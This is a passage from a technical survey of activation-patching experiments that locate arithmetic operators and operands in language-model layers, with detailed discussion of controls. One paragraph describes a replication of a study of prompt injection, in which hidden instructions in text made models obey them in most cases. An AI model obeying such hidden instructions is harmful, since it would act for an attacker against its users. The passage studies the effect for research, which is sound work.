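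The pairs probably also differ in a number, because an extra step usually brings an extra quantity and the padding clause contains no digits. Patching the question would then remove an operand along with the operation. This is unlikely to explain the whole result. In Qu and Gomes' separate experiment with operands, two versions of a story differed only in their numbers, and the effect of patching the question stayed strong up to layer 39. If the extra number had caused the first result, the effect in the first experiment should have lasted just as long.

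The model also moves the numbers to the position before the answer more abruptly than it moves the operations. Patching only the attention output at that position had an effect of 0.32 at layer 40 and none immediately afterwards, so much of the transfer happens in a single layer. The transfer of the operations runs from about layer 22 to layer 36. This may be because a problem with several steps has several operations to collect, though the experiments don't test that.

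### Where distracting sentences do their damage

A sentence that sounds relevant but requires no calculation can make a model fail a problem it would otherwise solve. Adding one lowered Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy with written steps from 95% to 78%. A neutral sentence containing the same number lowered it only to 90%.

Qu and Gomes took 346 question pairs in which the model solved the neutral version but failed the distracting one, and replaced the distracting question's states with the neutral question's. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the correct answer. By layer 36, the effect had dropped to 0.10. The effect drops over the same layers as in the experiment with an extra step, which suggests that the distracting sentence interferes with the choice of operations rather than the numbers.

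They then identified 297 attention heads in layers 23 to 36 that respond to the distracting sentence. Switching them off on problems without any distraction reduced accuracy from 100% to 2%, while switching off 297 random heads from other layers left it at 98%. The mistakes are the most direct evidence that these layers deal with operations. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city, and the model must find how long it takes to cover the whole city. With the random heads off, the model chose the right operations but made an arithmetic error, answering 5,570 instead of 5,572. With the 297 selected heads off, it worked out the time per mile but never multiplied, and answered 398. Two annotators who didn't know which heads were off both blamed wrong or missing operations for 91% of the failures they read from the selected heads, compared with 10% for the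 random heads.

The random heads all came from outside layers 23 to 36, so the comparison is better evidence that those layers matter than that the 297 selected heads do. Other heads from the same layers might have done similar damage. However, doubling the output of the 134 selected heads that work against the distraction corrected 51% of the failed problems, compared with 19% for random heads.

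### Comparing the depths

The table gives each layer number as a percentage of the number of layers in the model. Some studies count layers from 0 and others from 1, which shifts the percentages by about three points in a 32-layer model.

| Study | Model and layers | Prompt and answer | What changed between runs | Operator at the last position | Operands at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
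| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-J, 28 | Expressions and short questions, direct answer | Operands or operator | 11–18 (39–64%) | 11–18 (39–64%) |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, 32 | Expressions, direct answer | Whole prompt | 2 (6%) | 15–16 (47–50%) |
| *All for One* | Llama-3 8B, 32 | Expressions, direct answer | Operands, replaced by averages | Not varied | 15–16 (47–50%) |
| Yan | Llama-3 8B, 32 | Additions, direct answer | Operands | Not varied | By 17 (53%) |
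| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | Llama-3.1 8B, 32 | Calendar questions, direct answer | Offset or starting day | Not varied | Offset 15 (47%), day by about 18 (56%) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, 32 | One-step stories, direct answer | Operator or operands | 13–14 (41–44%) | 15–16 (47–50%) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B, 48 | One-step stories, direct answer | Operator or operands | 29–32 (60–67%) | By about 36 (75%) |
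| Qu and Gomes | Llama-3.3 70B, 80 | Multi-step stories, mostly written steps | One extra operation, or operands | Plan by 36 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Qu and Gomes | Gemma 2 9B, 42 | Multi-step stories, mostly written steps | One extra operation, or operands | Plan by 27 (64%) | 32 (76%) |
| Qu and Gomes | Qwen 2.5 14B, 48 | Multi-step stories, mostly written steps | One extra operation, or operands | Plan by 31 (65%) | 37 (77%) |

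The closest comparison is on Qwen 2.5 14B, because both word-problem studies used its instruction-tuned version. Cheng and colleagues place the operator at layers 29 to 32, and Qu and Gomes place the completed plan at layer 31. The studies used different problems, patches and scores, which makes this agreement much more convincing. The operand results agree slightly less well, because Qu and Gomes find that the operands arrive at layer 37, one layer after Cheng and colleagues see the calculation begin. A difference in layer numbering could explain this gap.

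The two Llama models that solved stories also agree when layers are measured as a share of depth. The operator arrives at 41 to 44% in the 8B model and the plan is ready at 45% in the 70B model, with the operands at about half depth in both. Nikankin and colleagues provide some independent support from bare expressions, where a probe could decode the finished answer from layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3 8B and from layer 39 of 80 in Llama-3 70B. The share of depth may stay roughly constant within a family of models, though two sizes are limited evidence. It clearly differs between families, since both Qwen and Gemma reach the same stage at around 65%.

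The operator, or the plan, appeared in earlier layers than the operands in every study that measured the depth of both. These studies tested stories in Llama, Qwen and Gemma and bare expressions in Llama-3 8B. Stolfo and colleagues' results are compatible with this order but don't test it.

"Middle layers" is a fair description of where the operator appears in stories. For bare expressions, the only specific layer reported is layer 2. The two studies differed in more than their prompts, so the gap between layers 2 and 13 in Llama-3 8B may not come only from the extra processing a story requires. Nikankin and colleagues used the base model and patched single heads, while Cheng and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model and patched whole layers as well as blocks. Tuning might change the layer where the operator appears, and a head that copies a symbol early may supply only part of what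 the later layers use.

Another difference is that some of Qu and Gomes' experiments let the model write out its steps. Llama-3.3 70B solves only 24% of their problems when it has to answer directly, so the experiments with direct answers cover an easier selection than those with written steps. With written steps, the model doesn't need to hold the whole calculation at one position, because it can work out one operation, write down the result and read it back later. In Cheng and colleagues' stories, by contrast, the one operator has to reach the last position in a single pass.

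A cross-prompt sweep over bare expressions would show what the head in layer 2 contributes. Suppose a researcher copies the last-position state from "5 + 3 =" into "11 − 7 =", one layer at a time. If that head supplies all the operator information that later layers use, the answer should change to 18 for patches from layer 2 up to about layer 14. If the heads in layers 13 and 14 supply the rest, 18 should rarely appear for patches at earlier layers, because those heads would still read "−" from the receiving prompt. None of the studies in the table ran this sweep. Running it on both the base and the tuned model, with stories as well as expressions, would also separate the effects of prompt and tuning.

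## Which controls separate the operator from the prompt's format?

Several studies can identify the same layer without having found the operator there. If subtraction stories in every dataset use words such as "loses" and "gives away", researchers could all arrive at the same layer by tracking those words. A copied state also reflects the source prompt's length, notation and expected type of answer, any of which might change the answer to the receiving prompt. To rule out a suspected cause, a researcher needs a patch that transfers it without changing the operator, or one that changes only the operator.

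In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) used cross-prompt patches to test whether attention heads can carry a computation into another prompt. None of the tested heads did so cleanly. Quirke matched the two prompts in each pair on template, candidate answers, answer format and token position. Word problems can rarely be matched this closely because changing the operator requires changing the story, so the remaining differences need separate controls.

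### Length and position

Suppose the source prompt is "x − y =" and the receiving prompt is a story of 30 tokens. In the source prompt, the operands are one and three tokens before the final "=". In the story, they may be 10 and 20 tokens back. If the copied state encodes the operands' relative positions, later layers may attend to the wrong tokens. The composed answer would then not appear even if the operator had transferred. A length mismatch can also lower the original answer's probability, which might be mistaken for the start of a transfer.

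Padding the shorter prompt, as Qu and Gomes did, removes the difference in length. Ending both prompts with the same words also helps, because the tokens just before the last position then match. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) rewrote four questions so that each had 14 tokens and ended with the same nine, in order to compare how strongly different questions make a model attend to the same passage of text.

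Padding adds its own words, so both operators should get the same padding equally often. To measure the effect of length directly, one can add a neutral sentence without numbers to a 5 + 3 story and copy the state from the longer version into the original. The operator, operands and answer are the same in both, so if the model predicts "8" less strongly after the copy, the cause is the extra sentence or the shift in position.

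### Wording that goes with the operator

In the examples that Cheng and colleagues print, verb tense can reveal the operator. All three multiplication stories open in the present tense ("uses", "recedes", "blocks") and all three division stories are in the past ("used", "retreated", "blocked"). A probe could separate the two operations perfectly by tense alone, though later layers are unlikely to divide just because a verb is in the past tense. Question wording is a more serious problem. In the two-operator examples, the story for x + y + z ends with "Total stamps?" and the one for x − y − z ends with "How many remain?". Because these words come at the very end, they can easily influence the last position.

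Random pairing leaves such cues in place, so the researcher has to write stories in which each cue appears with both operators, which Quirke calls counterbalancing:

| Verb | Calls for 5 + 3 | Calls for 5 − 3 |
|---|---|---|
| buys | Mia has 5 apples and buys 3 more. How many does she have now? | Mia buys 3 apples and then has 5. How many did she have before? |
| eats | Mia eats 3 apples and then has 5. How many did she have before? | Mia has 5 apples and eats 3. How many does she have now? |

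The question words are balanced too, since "now" and "before" each appear once in both columns. Copying from an "eats" story that calls for addition into an "eats" story that calls for subtraction changes the operator and keeps the verb. If the model then adds, the verb can't be the cause. Copying from a "buys" subtraction into an "eats" subtraction changes the verb and keeps the operator, so the answer should stay at 2. If it moves towards 8, the state carries something like "Mia gained apples".

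These stories have two drawbacks. Models probably find the "before" questions harder, which leaves fewer usable problems, since only those the model solves are useful. The "before" stories also mention 3 first, so their subtraction is the second number minus the first. A state that encodes this order as well as the operation would turn a 5 + 3 story into 3 − 5, making the composed answer −2, so it is worth tracking the minus sign as a possible first token of the answer.

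A word that names the variable under study can distort a comparison if it appears in only one kind of prompt. Mazaheri's prompts contain a passage in some language, a table that assigns letters to four languages, and a question that may or may not require the model to identify the passage's language. Mazaheri measured how much more readable the language was in the model's state when the question required it. This difference was 26% larger when the table appeared only in the prompts that needed it, because the language's name then appeared in one prompt but not the other. In word problems, "total", "difference" and "each" could have the same effect.

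### Notation and the expected answer

A story with letters leads the model to begin its answer with "x", so a state copied from it lowers the probability of every number. In their accuracy tests, Cheng and colleagues told the model to give an expression for stories with letters, with brackets where necessary, and an integer for ordinary stories. If the patching prompts kept these instructions, the copied state may also have made the model more likely to write an expression.

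Cheng and colleagues left out the control that separates operator from format, which is a same-operator patch from an x + y story into a 5 + 3 story. The model should still add after this patch, so any effect on the answers "8" and "2" comes from the format.

This control can't show whether the letters or the expected answer type caused the effect, because an x + y story always has both. A prompt from another of Cheng and colleagues' accuracy tests could help separate them. It contains a story with ordinary numbers, but the model must answer with an expression, such as 12 × (50/60), instead of the result. Used as a source, this prompt would have the same notation as the receiving prompt and the same answer type as the symbolic source. If it lowers "8" as much as a source with letters does, the answer type is enough to explain the drop.

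The letters are easy to vary. Cheng and colleagues found that reversing the order of the letters lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy at writing expressions on GSM8K from 45.7% to 42.8%, and using random letters lowered it to 41.0%. So most of the problems remain usable when the expected first token is "y" or "h". If "x" itself plays no special part, the curves for "2" and "8" shouldn't change much.

### Familiar answers

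A patch from "5 + 3 =" may make 8 and nearby numbers more likely without transferring addition. Quirke's same-answer control uses a source that has the same answer as the receiving prompt but requires a different computation. For the receiving prompt "11 − 7 =", the source could be "1 + 3 =", since both give 4. Copying the source's answer would then favor 4 over the composed answer, 18 (11 + 7), so a copied answer can't explain a rise in 18. Stolfo and colleagues also used pairs with equal answers, but they kept the operator fixed to find which blocks carried the result.

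The test can also be reversed, with "20 − 2 =" as the source. Its answer, 18, matches the composed answer, but its operator is subtraction, the same as in the receiving prompt. Under the operator account, this patch should have no effect at the middle layers. If it raises 18 as much as the "5 + 3 =" patch does, the state contains a result, or something close to one, earlier than would be expected under that account.

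When comparing two sources, it makes sense to choose ones with the same answer, such as 5 + 3 and 10 − 2. Any effect of the number 8 on the receiving run is then present in both.

### Damage from any foreign state

Replacing a state with one from another prompt may disrupt the computation whatever the new state contains. The random-vector control measures how much of the effect this could explain. It moves the receiving prompt's state $h_R$ as far as the real patch from $h_S$ does, but in a random direction $u$ of length 1:

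$$\tilde h = h_R + \lVert h_S - h_R \rVert \, u$$

A simpler version replaces the state with a random vector of the same length as $h_S$. This usually changes the state much more than the real patch does. If the two real states are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the real patch moves the state by about 0.45 times its length. A random vector with thousands of entries is almost perpendicular to any given state, so inserting one moves the state by about 1.41 times its length, more than three times as far.

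Even a random change of the same size as the patch may be too weak a control, because it may barely affect the directions that later layers use. A state from an unrelated prompt, such as "The capital of France is", is a useful second control because the model produces it naturally and the prompt involves no arithmetic.

Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, proves that no analysis of the original curve can replace these extra patches. Two models could produce the same curve with real sources, even though random vectors work as well as real sources in one model and much less well in the other. A verdict based only on the curve must be the same for both models, so it will be wrong about one of them. In the worst case, no rule based on the curve alone does better than chance. Tai's experiments used prompts with misleading examples or puzzles that led models to wrong answers, and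 patched in states from a plain version of the same problem. In two of the four settings, these states had at most a small advantage over random vectors.

Mogford ran into this problem when replicating *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a 2026 study of why models obey instructions hidden in other text. The original hidden text succeeded in 75% of 16 cases, while a reworded version mostly failed. Copying the internal states of the reworded text into the run on the original lowered the success rate to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much, so the drop doesn't show that the copied states carried whatever made the rewording fail.

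The patch therefore passed a positive control, because it could change the model's behaviour, but failed a specificity control, because its content made no measurable difference. With only 16 cases, each about six percentage points of the result, the test could easily have missed a modest specific effect.

Mogford's outcome was easy to produce by accident, because almost any disturbance might stop the hidden instructions from working. A patch from 5 + 3 into 11 − 7 is less likely to give the expected result by accident, since damage alone would not be expected to make the model answer 18. The risk is greater for patches from stories with letters, because a disturbance that mainly lowers the score for "8" could leave "2" with a higher score.

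The opposite check, which Quirke calls a same-prompt control, is to patch a prompt with its own state. The log-probabilities should stay the same, apart from rounding. If they change, the code is probably reading from one place and writing to another, for example because padding in a batch has shifted the last token. This check can't catch an error that affects saving and inserting equally, such as using the second-to-last position for both. Patching the top layer from a different prompt would reveal that mistake, because the output should then match the source run.

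### A general rise in all numbers

Comparing the composed answer with unrelated numbers removes any rise that all numbers share, provided the numbers are similar in size. For 5 + 3 patched into 11 − 7, the composed answer is 11 + 7 = 18, and 17, 19 and 20 would be suitable comparisons. 16 and 21 would be unsuitable because they equal 11 + 5 and 7 × 3, which mix operands from the two prompts.

Mazaheri devised a score of this kind for a different variable, the language of a passage. The experiment transferred this variable between prompts in Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt had its own table matching languages to letters, and the model had to give the letter for the passage's language. Mazaheri copied the states of the last twelve tokens because patching only the last one had no reliable effect on the chosen letter. If the copied states carry the source passage's language, the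 model should look up that language in the receiving prompt's table and answer with its letter.

The model chose among four letters: the original answer, the predicted answer and two distractors. With $a$ for the chosen letter, $s_d$ for the predicted one and $D$ for the set of distractors, the distractor-corrected score is

$$\hat\Delta = P(a = s_d) - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} P(a = s)$$

If a patch merely destroys the computation and the model picks a letter at random, each letter has a probability of 1/4 and the score is 0. Comparing with the unpatched run would be misleading. A model that solves the problem almost never gives the predicted letter, so a patch that destroyed the computation would still raise that letter's probability by about 0.25. In one of Mazaheri's runs, this comparison produced six false positives.

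Mazaheri repeated the sweep with three different random pairings of source and receiving prompts:

| Layers patched | Corrected score, range over pairings | Share of original answers |
|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | About 0 | 91–93% |
| 36 | 0.07 to 0.11 | 81% |
| 39 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 55% |
| 42 | 0.32 to 0.38 | 53% |
| 45 | 0.23 to 0.34 | 45% |
| 48–57 | 0.14 to 0.32 | 17–21% |

The score is still positive in the highest layers, but Mazaheri doesn't count those results as transfers of the language, because the model can barely solve the receiving problem any more. A perfect transfer would also reduce the share of original answers to zero, so detecting damage requires looking at which answers replace them. At layer 39, a score of 0.37 with 55% original answers implies that the model chose the predicted letter about 39% of the time and each distractor only 3%. In layers 48 to 57, a typical score of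 0.2 with 19% original answers implies about 40% for the predicted letter and 20% for each distractor. The predicted letter is about equally common in both cases, but in the higher layers the distractors are as common as the original answer. The patch at layer 39 therefore seems to change the language and leave the rest of the task intact.

The score assumes that a broken model chooses evenly among the possible answers, which isn't quite true. After patches that destroyed the computation, Mazaheri's model picked some letters 46% of the time and others only 6%. Most of this bias averaged out because the letters changed from prompt to prompt, leaving an error of about 0.015 in either direction. The bias could be worse in arithmetic, because a broken model may well produce small or round numbers more often, and composed answers aren't spread evenly over all numbers. To reduce this bias, one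 could choose comparison numbers that the model is about as likely to produce as the composed answer after a random-vector patch.

### Subtracting the effect of format

Unrelated numbers can't correct for a format effect that favours the composed answer in particular. If states from stories with letters make the model favour 2, then "2" will score higher than every comparison number after a patch from x − y, whether or not the model subtracts. The same-operator source should have the same effect, so subtracting its effect can correct for this. This is an example of difference-in-differences, which economists use to compare the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group.

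Let $o$ be the original answer and $c$ the composed answer. After a patch from source $S$ at layer $l$, the gap between them is

$$G_l(S) = \log p_l(c \mid S) - \log p_l(o \mid S)$$

and the patch has changed this gap by $\Delta_l(S) = G_l(S) - G_0$, where $G_0$ is the gap in the unpatched run. Now take two sources in the same format. $S_{\neq}$ calls for a different operator from the receiving prompt, and $S_{=}$ calls for the same one. The corrected score is

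$$D_l = \Delta_l(S_{\neq}) - \Delta_l(S_{=})$$

Both terms score the same two answer tokens. If the receiving prompt is 5 + 3 and the sources are x − y and x + y, the tokens are "2" and "8" in both terms. The composed answer for the x + y source is 5 + 3 = 8, so using it as $c$ in the second term would compare "8" with itself and give 0 regardless of the patch's effect.

$G_0$ appears in both terms and cancels, so $D_l$ is the gap after one patch minus the gap after the other. Each gap also equals a difference between logits, so the probability assigned to "x" doesn't affect it.

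If the effects of operator and format add up on the logit scale, the different-operator patch changes the gap by $O_l + F_l$ and the same-operator patch changes it by $F_l$. The score $D_l$ then equals the operator effect, $O_l$.

Two invented six-layer models both have unpatched log-probabilities of −6.0 for "2" and −0.1 for "8", so $G_0 = -5.9$. In both, patching layer 3 from x − y changes these to −3.0 and −5.0. This raises the gap by 7.9 to 2.0, and "2" is now more likely than "8". On a plot of the two log-probabilities, this looks like a successful transfer in both models.

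They differ in how they respond to x + y. In model A, this patch at layer 3 gives −6.9 for "2" and −2.0 for "8". The gap is −4.9, a change of only 1.0, so $D_3 = 7.9 - 1.0 = 6.9$. In model B, it gives −3.1 and −4.9. The gap is 1.8, a change of 7.7, so $D_3 = 0.2$. Perhaps letters stop model B from calculating, and it falls back on digits that are common in algebra. The table gives the change in the gap at every layer:

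| Layer | x − y source, both models | x + y source, model A | Corrected score, model A | x + y source, model B | Corrected score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 7.0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 |

The raw curve for x − y is the same in both models, but the corrected curve has a clear peak in model A and is flat in model B. Patching at layer 6 reproduces the source run, in which "2" and "8" are equally unlikely. This closes the original gap of 5.9 without transferring anything, and the correction removes this effect.

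The score $D_l$ removes only what the two sources share. Wording that changes with the operator therefore still affects it unless the templates are balanced. Damage also remains if the x − y state is further from the receiving state than the x + y state is, so both distances are worth reporting. The effects may also not be additive, for example if letters make the model less sensitive to any operator. A simple check is to calculate $D_l$ from two different x + y stories, which should give about 0 at every layer. If it doesn't, the stories differ too much for a single control story to be enough.

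A large $D_l$ also doesn't guarantee a changed answer. If "2" goes from 1/365 as likely as "8" to half as likely, $D_l$ is large but "8" is still the more likely answer. Quirke therefore requires the order of the answers to change, which happens only if $G_l(S_{\neq})$ is positive.

### A design for one experiment

A researcher could combine these controls in a single experiment on one model, with templates that use each verb and question word with both operators. The receiving prompts would be stories with numbers that the model solves. For a story that calls for 5 + 3, the table lists what should happen at the middle layers to the gap between "2" and "8" if the original result came from the operator, the format or disruption:

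| Source of the patch | Operator | Format | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with letters, x − y | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Story with letters, x + y | Little change | Rises equally | Rises about equally |
| Story with numbers, 9 − 6 | Rises | Little change | Rises |
| Random vector at equal distance | Little change | Little change | Rises about equally |
| The receiving prompt's own state | No change | No change | No change |
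| Corrected score, x − y minus x + y | Peak in the middle layers | Flat | Flat |

Real results may well be mixed. For example, if format accounts for 3 of a raw rise of 8, the corrected curve would still peak, but lower. Scoring both "2" and "15" after patches from x − y and x × y would also show which operator was transferred.

The whole set should also be run in reverse, with x + y copied into 5 − 3. A general push towards small numbers would raise "2" relative to "8" in both directions, but addition should lower it in the reverse direction. Half the difference between the two changes therefore gives the operator's effect without the push. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, ran both directions in models that take speech as input. They swapped states between recordings of the same speaker saying the same or nearly the same words with different emotions. In Qwen2.5-Omni,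 a state from a happy recording raised the log-odds of "happy" over "sad" by 0.9, and the reverse patch lowered them by 0.9. All 16 shifts, across four models and two pairs of emotions, had the expected sign.

Patching doesn't have to work equally well in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the state that is enough to produce a behaviour may differ from the state needed to maintain it. Suppose a model subtracts only if two separate components both indicate subtraction, and otherwise adds. Copying one of them from a subtraction problem into an addition problem changes nothing, because the other still indicates addition. Copying one from an addition problem into a subtraction problem is enough to make the model add, but a random vector might do the same by erasing the indication of subtraction. If addition is the default, transferring subtraction into an addition problem is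 therefore much stronger evidence than the reverse, and the random-vector control is most important when the receiving prompt is a subtraction problem.

The researcher should choose the layer on one set of templates and test it on another, because picking the highest of 32 noisy layer scores will overstate the effect. Tai similarly recommends fixing the layer before running the control patches. Mazaheri chose layer 39 from a preliminary test on 20 examples, and one attention head in that layer from a test on those 20 and five more. The corrected score at layer 39 was 0.40 on those 25 examples and 0.36 on 55 new ones, so in this case the choice exaggerated the effect only slightly. The held-out templates should use different verbs and questions, since changing only the names and numbers in a story would test very little.

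Confidence intervals should treat the template as the unit, as those of Qu and Gomes do. Suppose there are 150 templates with 20 problems each, and half of the variation in the score lies between templates. The number of independent problems that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{3000}{1 + 19 \times 0.5} \approx 286$$

where $n$ is the total number of problems, $m$ the number per template and $\rho$ the share of variation between templates. Treating all 3,000 as independent would make the interval about three times too narrow. The usual remedy is to draw templates at random with replacement, recalculate the whole corrected curve, and repeat this several thousand times. Because each patch involves two stories, it is easiest to use one set of templates for sources and another for receiving prompts, and to resample both.

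Finally, the researcher should repeat the experiment with several random pairings of sources and receiving prompts. Mazaheri tested 42 components with four different pairings in a task that involved tracking objects as they changed places. The four pairings found significant effects for 21, 19, 15 and 23 components, but only 14 components were significant every time. Most of the unstable ones were single attention heads with very small effects, while results for whole layers and blocks were stable.

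## Does the transferred state still act as an operator under matched controls?

Quirke applied several of these controls to attention heads in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts covered five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparisons between numbers, properties such as odd and even, dates, and clock times. Within each kind, the same template could call for opposite operations, such as finding the time three hours before or after four o'clock. Quirke ran the transfer test with its full set of controls on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

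To choose the heads, Quirke set each head's output to zero at every position and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. A head's score was the drop on one kind of task minus the largest drop on any other kind, including factual questions. Quirke took the five highest-scoring heads for each combination as candidates for carrying the operation.

### Four kinds of evidence about one head

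Quirke separates four things that an experiment can show about a head:

- Necessity means that removing the head's output damages the task.
- Decodability means that a probe can read task information from the output.
- Same-prompt repair means that putting the head's original output back, after removing it, undoes the damage.
- Cross-prompt transfer means that copying the output from a prompt that calls for another operation makes the model perform that operation.

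Qwen's heads for clock times did well on the first three tests. Zeroing all five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats (one nat is a change of 1 in log-probability) on clock-time questions and by at most 0.486 nats on other tasks. A probe identified the kind of task from each of Qwen's sets of five heads with 77 to 91% accuracy. The probe result is the weakest of the three because random heads from the same layers did as well or better, and because identifying a question as being about clock times doesn't show whether the heads encode addition or subtraction.

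The highest-scoring head was in layer 0, the first layer. Restoring its output at the question positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. So this head matters while the model processes the question, which is when it must determine the operation.

Quirke then copied the head's outputs from a question that required addition into one that required subtraction. The log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where both questions required subtraction, the log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.338, making it about 3.8 times as likely. The increase in the first case therefore doesn't show that the patch partially transferred addition.

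Subtracting the effect of the same-operator source leaves an operator effect of $1.209 - 1.338 = -0.129$. The same-operator source produces a slightly larger rise without changing the operator, so the rise must come from something else in the head's output, such as the source's numbers and wording. Answers that were impossible for the question also rose, which further suggests that the patch carried general context.

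Quirke gives no confidence interval for this comparison, and each kind of task had only 25 prompts, so the data don't exclude a small positive effect of the operator. A large effect is unlikely because the head is in the first layer, where it can only mix the starting vectors of separate tokens. It might copy the word "after" from the source, but the receiving question still contains "before", and heads in every later layer can read that word from its own position.

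### Heads that repair one prompt without changing another

The other heads with strong repair at the question's positions gave similar results. In the table, a repair of 1 means restoring the output undid all the damage, and a value above 1 means the correct answer became slightly more likely than it was originally. Quirke numbers the layers from 0.

| Model and task | Patched | Repair in the same prompt | Change in source answer's log-probability | Answers changed |
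|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, number properties | Head in layer 0 | 1.00 | +0.001 | 0.9% |
| Llama, comparisons | Head in layer 8 | 0.95 | −0.210 | 0% |
| Llama, comparisons | Head in layer 6 | 1.04 | −0.015 | 0% |
| Mistral, dates | Head in layer 25 | 1.02 | +0.001 | 0% |
| Mistral, dates | Five heads | 0.98 | −0.006 | 0% |
| Mistral, comparisons | Head in layer 8 | 0.95 | +0.126 | 4.6% |
| Mistral, comparisons | Five heads | 0.83 | +0.088 | 9.9% |

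Only the Mistral comparisons moved noticeably in the predicted direction. Copying all five heads from a "largest" question into a "smallest" question, or the reverse, changed about one answer in ten and lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 64.5%. Copying from a source with the same answer but a different operation lowered accuracy more, from 72.5% to 60.0%. A patch can change an answer by damaging the computation, so changed answers are weak evidence of transfer here.

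The two questions in a comparison pair use the same numbers, as in 5 + 3 and 5 − 3, so a positive result could have meant that either the operator or the answer had transferred. This ambiguity doesn't weaken the negative results, since neither seems to have transferred.

Ordinary arithmetic is largely missing from this evidence. Qwen's main arithmetic head, in layer 23, mattered while the model wrote its answer. Restoring it at the answer's positions repaired all the damage, while restoring it at the question's positions repaired 2%. Zeroing it changed 9.2% of arithmetic answers, but also up to 10.0% of answers in other tasks. The head probably helps to produce an answer after other components have chosen the operation. For Llama, Quirke reports transfer results only for number properties and comparisons, so they don't test addition against subtraction in the model where Cheng and colleagues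 found their clearest operator transfer.

The method of choosing heads may also exclude good candidates. Zeroing a head that carried "add" for both numbers and clock times would damage both kinds of task. Because the score subtracts the damage to one task from the damage to the other, such a head would rank low for both, even though the transfer test is meant to find reusable operators.

### An operator inside a longer expression

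A model might represent an operator separately only when it has to combine that operator with another operation. Quirke tested this in Qwen with expressions of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$, such as $(5 + 3) \times 2 = 16$ and $(5 - 3) \times 2 = 4$. Working with the residual stream instead of single heads, Quirke took the average difference between states from the addition and subtraction expressions and added it to the model's state while the model generated an answer.

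The model never gave the answer that the other inner operator would produce, in 32 trials in each direction. With no successes in 32 trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the success rate $p$ at which such a run of failures would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^{32} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/32} \approx 0.109$$

The true success rate is therefore probably below 11%, well short of the 30% that Quirke had set in advance as a meaningful effect. Expressions of the form $(a \pm b) + c$ gave the same result.

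The bound applies only to this direction at this layer. Quirke chose the layer where the direction best separated the two operators, but Xun's experiments with Pythia showed that a direction can separate two cases almost perfectly yet have little effect on the answer. In the multiplication form, the added vector clearly disturbed the model's output in one direction but hardly at all in the other, so one of the two zeros is weak evidence. Quirke also had no positive control, which would be a vector known to change the operation when added at that layer. An attempt to repeat the test in Llama failed its initial checks and gave no result.

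### Filling a gap and overriding a cue

A negative result means little if the method couldn't have detected a transfer. Quirke therefore tested the method on a kind of state that earlier work had already transferred between prompts.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that show a task through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then inserted one average at a time into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much each raised the probability of the correct answer. A function vector is the sum of the averages for the most effective heads:

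$$v_t = \sum_{(l,j) \in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{l,j}$$

Here $t$ is the task, $A$ is the chosen set of heads, and $\bar a^{\,t}_{l,j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $l$. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads. With no examples in the prompt, adding the vector to the state at the last position raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole state instead raised it to only 9.5%, so the outputs of a few well-chosen heads can induce a task more effectively than the whole state at that position.

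In Quirke's positive control, a vector of this kind raised Qwen's success on comparisons from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt did not specify the task. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at 0%. The vector had to override a competing instruction only in the second case. Most operator experiments resemble that case, because the receiving prompt already specifies an operator, as "11 − 7 =" specifies subtraction.

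The difference may arise because an inserted task vector works like a single example in the prompt, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that models roughly add small signals from each example, with more weight on examples that show the task clearly. If an inserted "largest" vector adds one example's signal to the same sum, it could be enough when the rest of the prompt specifies no operator but far too weak when the prompt specifies "smallest".

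Other experiments, however, show that an added vector can override a cue in the prompt. Todd and colleagues added their antonym vector to GPT-J's run on a prompt containing the phrase "can be understood as a synonym for", and the share of completions containing the antonym rose from 2.4% to 52.7%. This test was easier to pass than one with a single patch, because they added the vector again at each new token and accepted an antonym anywhere in the first five tokens. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026), adding one direction often changed the programming language or library of a model's code even when the prompt specified the opposite one. The effect was strong for common choices such as Python and NumPy but weaker for rarer ones such as CuPy, which suggests that the model's existing preferences affect the outcome.

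Replacing the whole state gives stronger overrides. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gave a model examples of one task and replaced a middle-layer state at the last position with one from another task. In one case, the examples mapped each letter to the next letter, and the inserted state came from prompts that capitalised letters. The model then capitalised 77% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the inserted task 78% and 95% of the time. Later layers could have read the original examples, which were still in the prompt, but the output mostly matched the inserted task. These prompts showed their task only through examples, which may be easier to override than an instruction.

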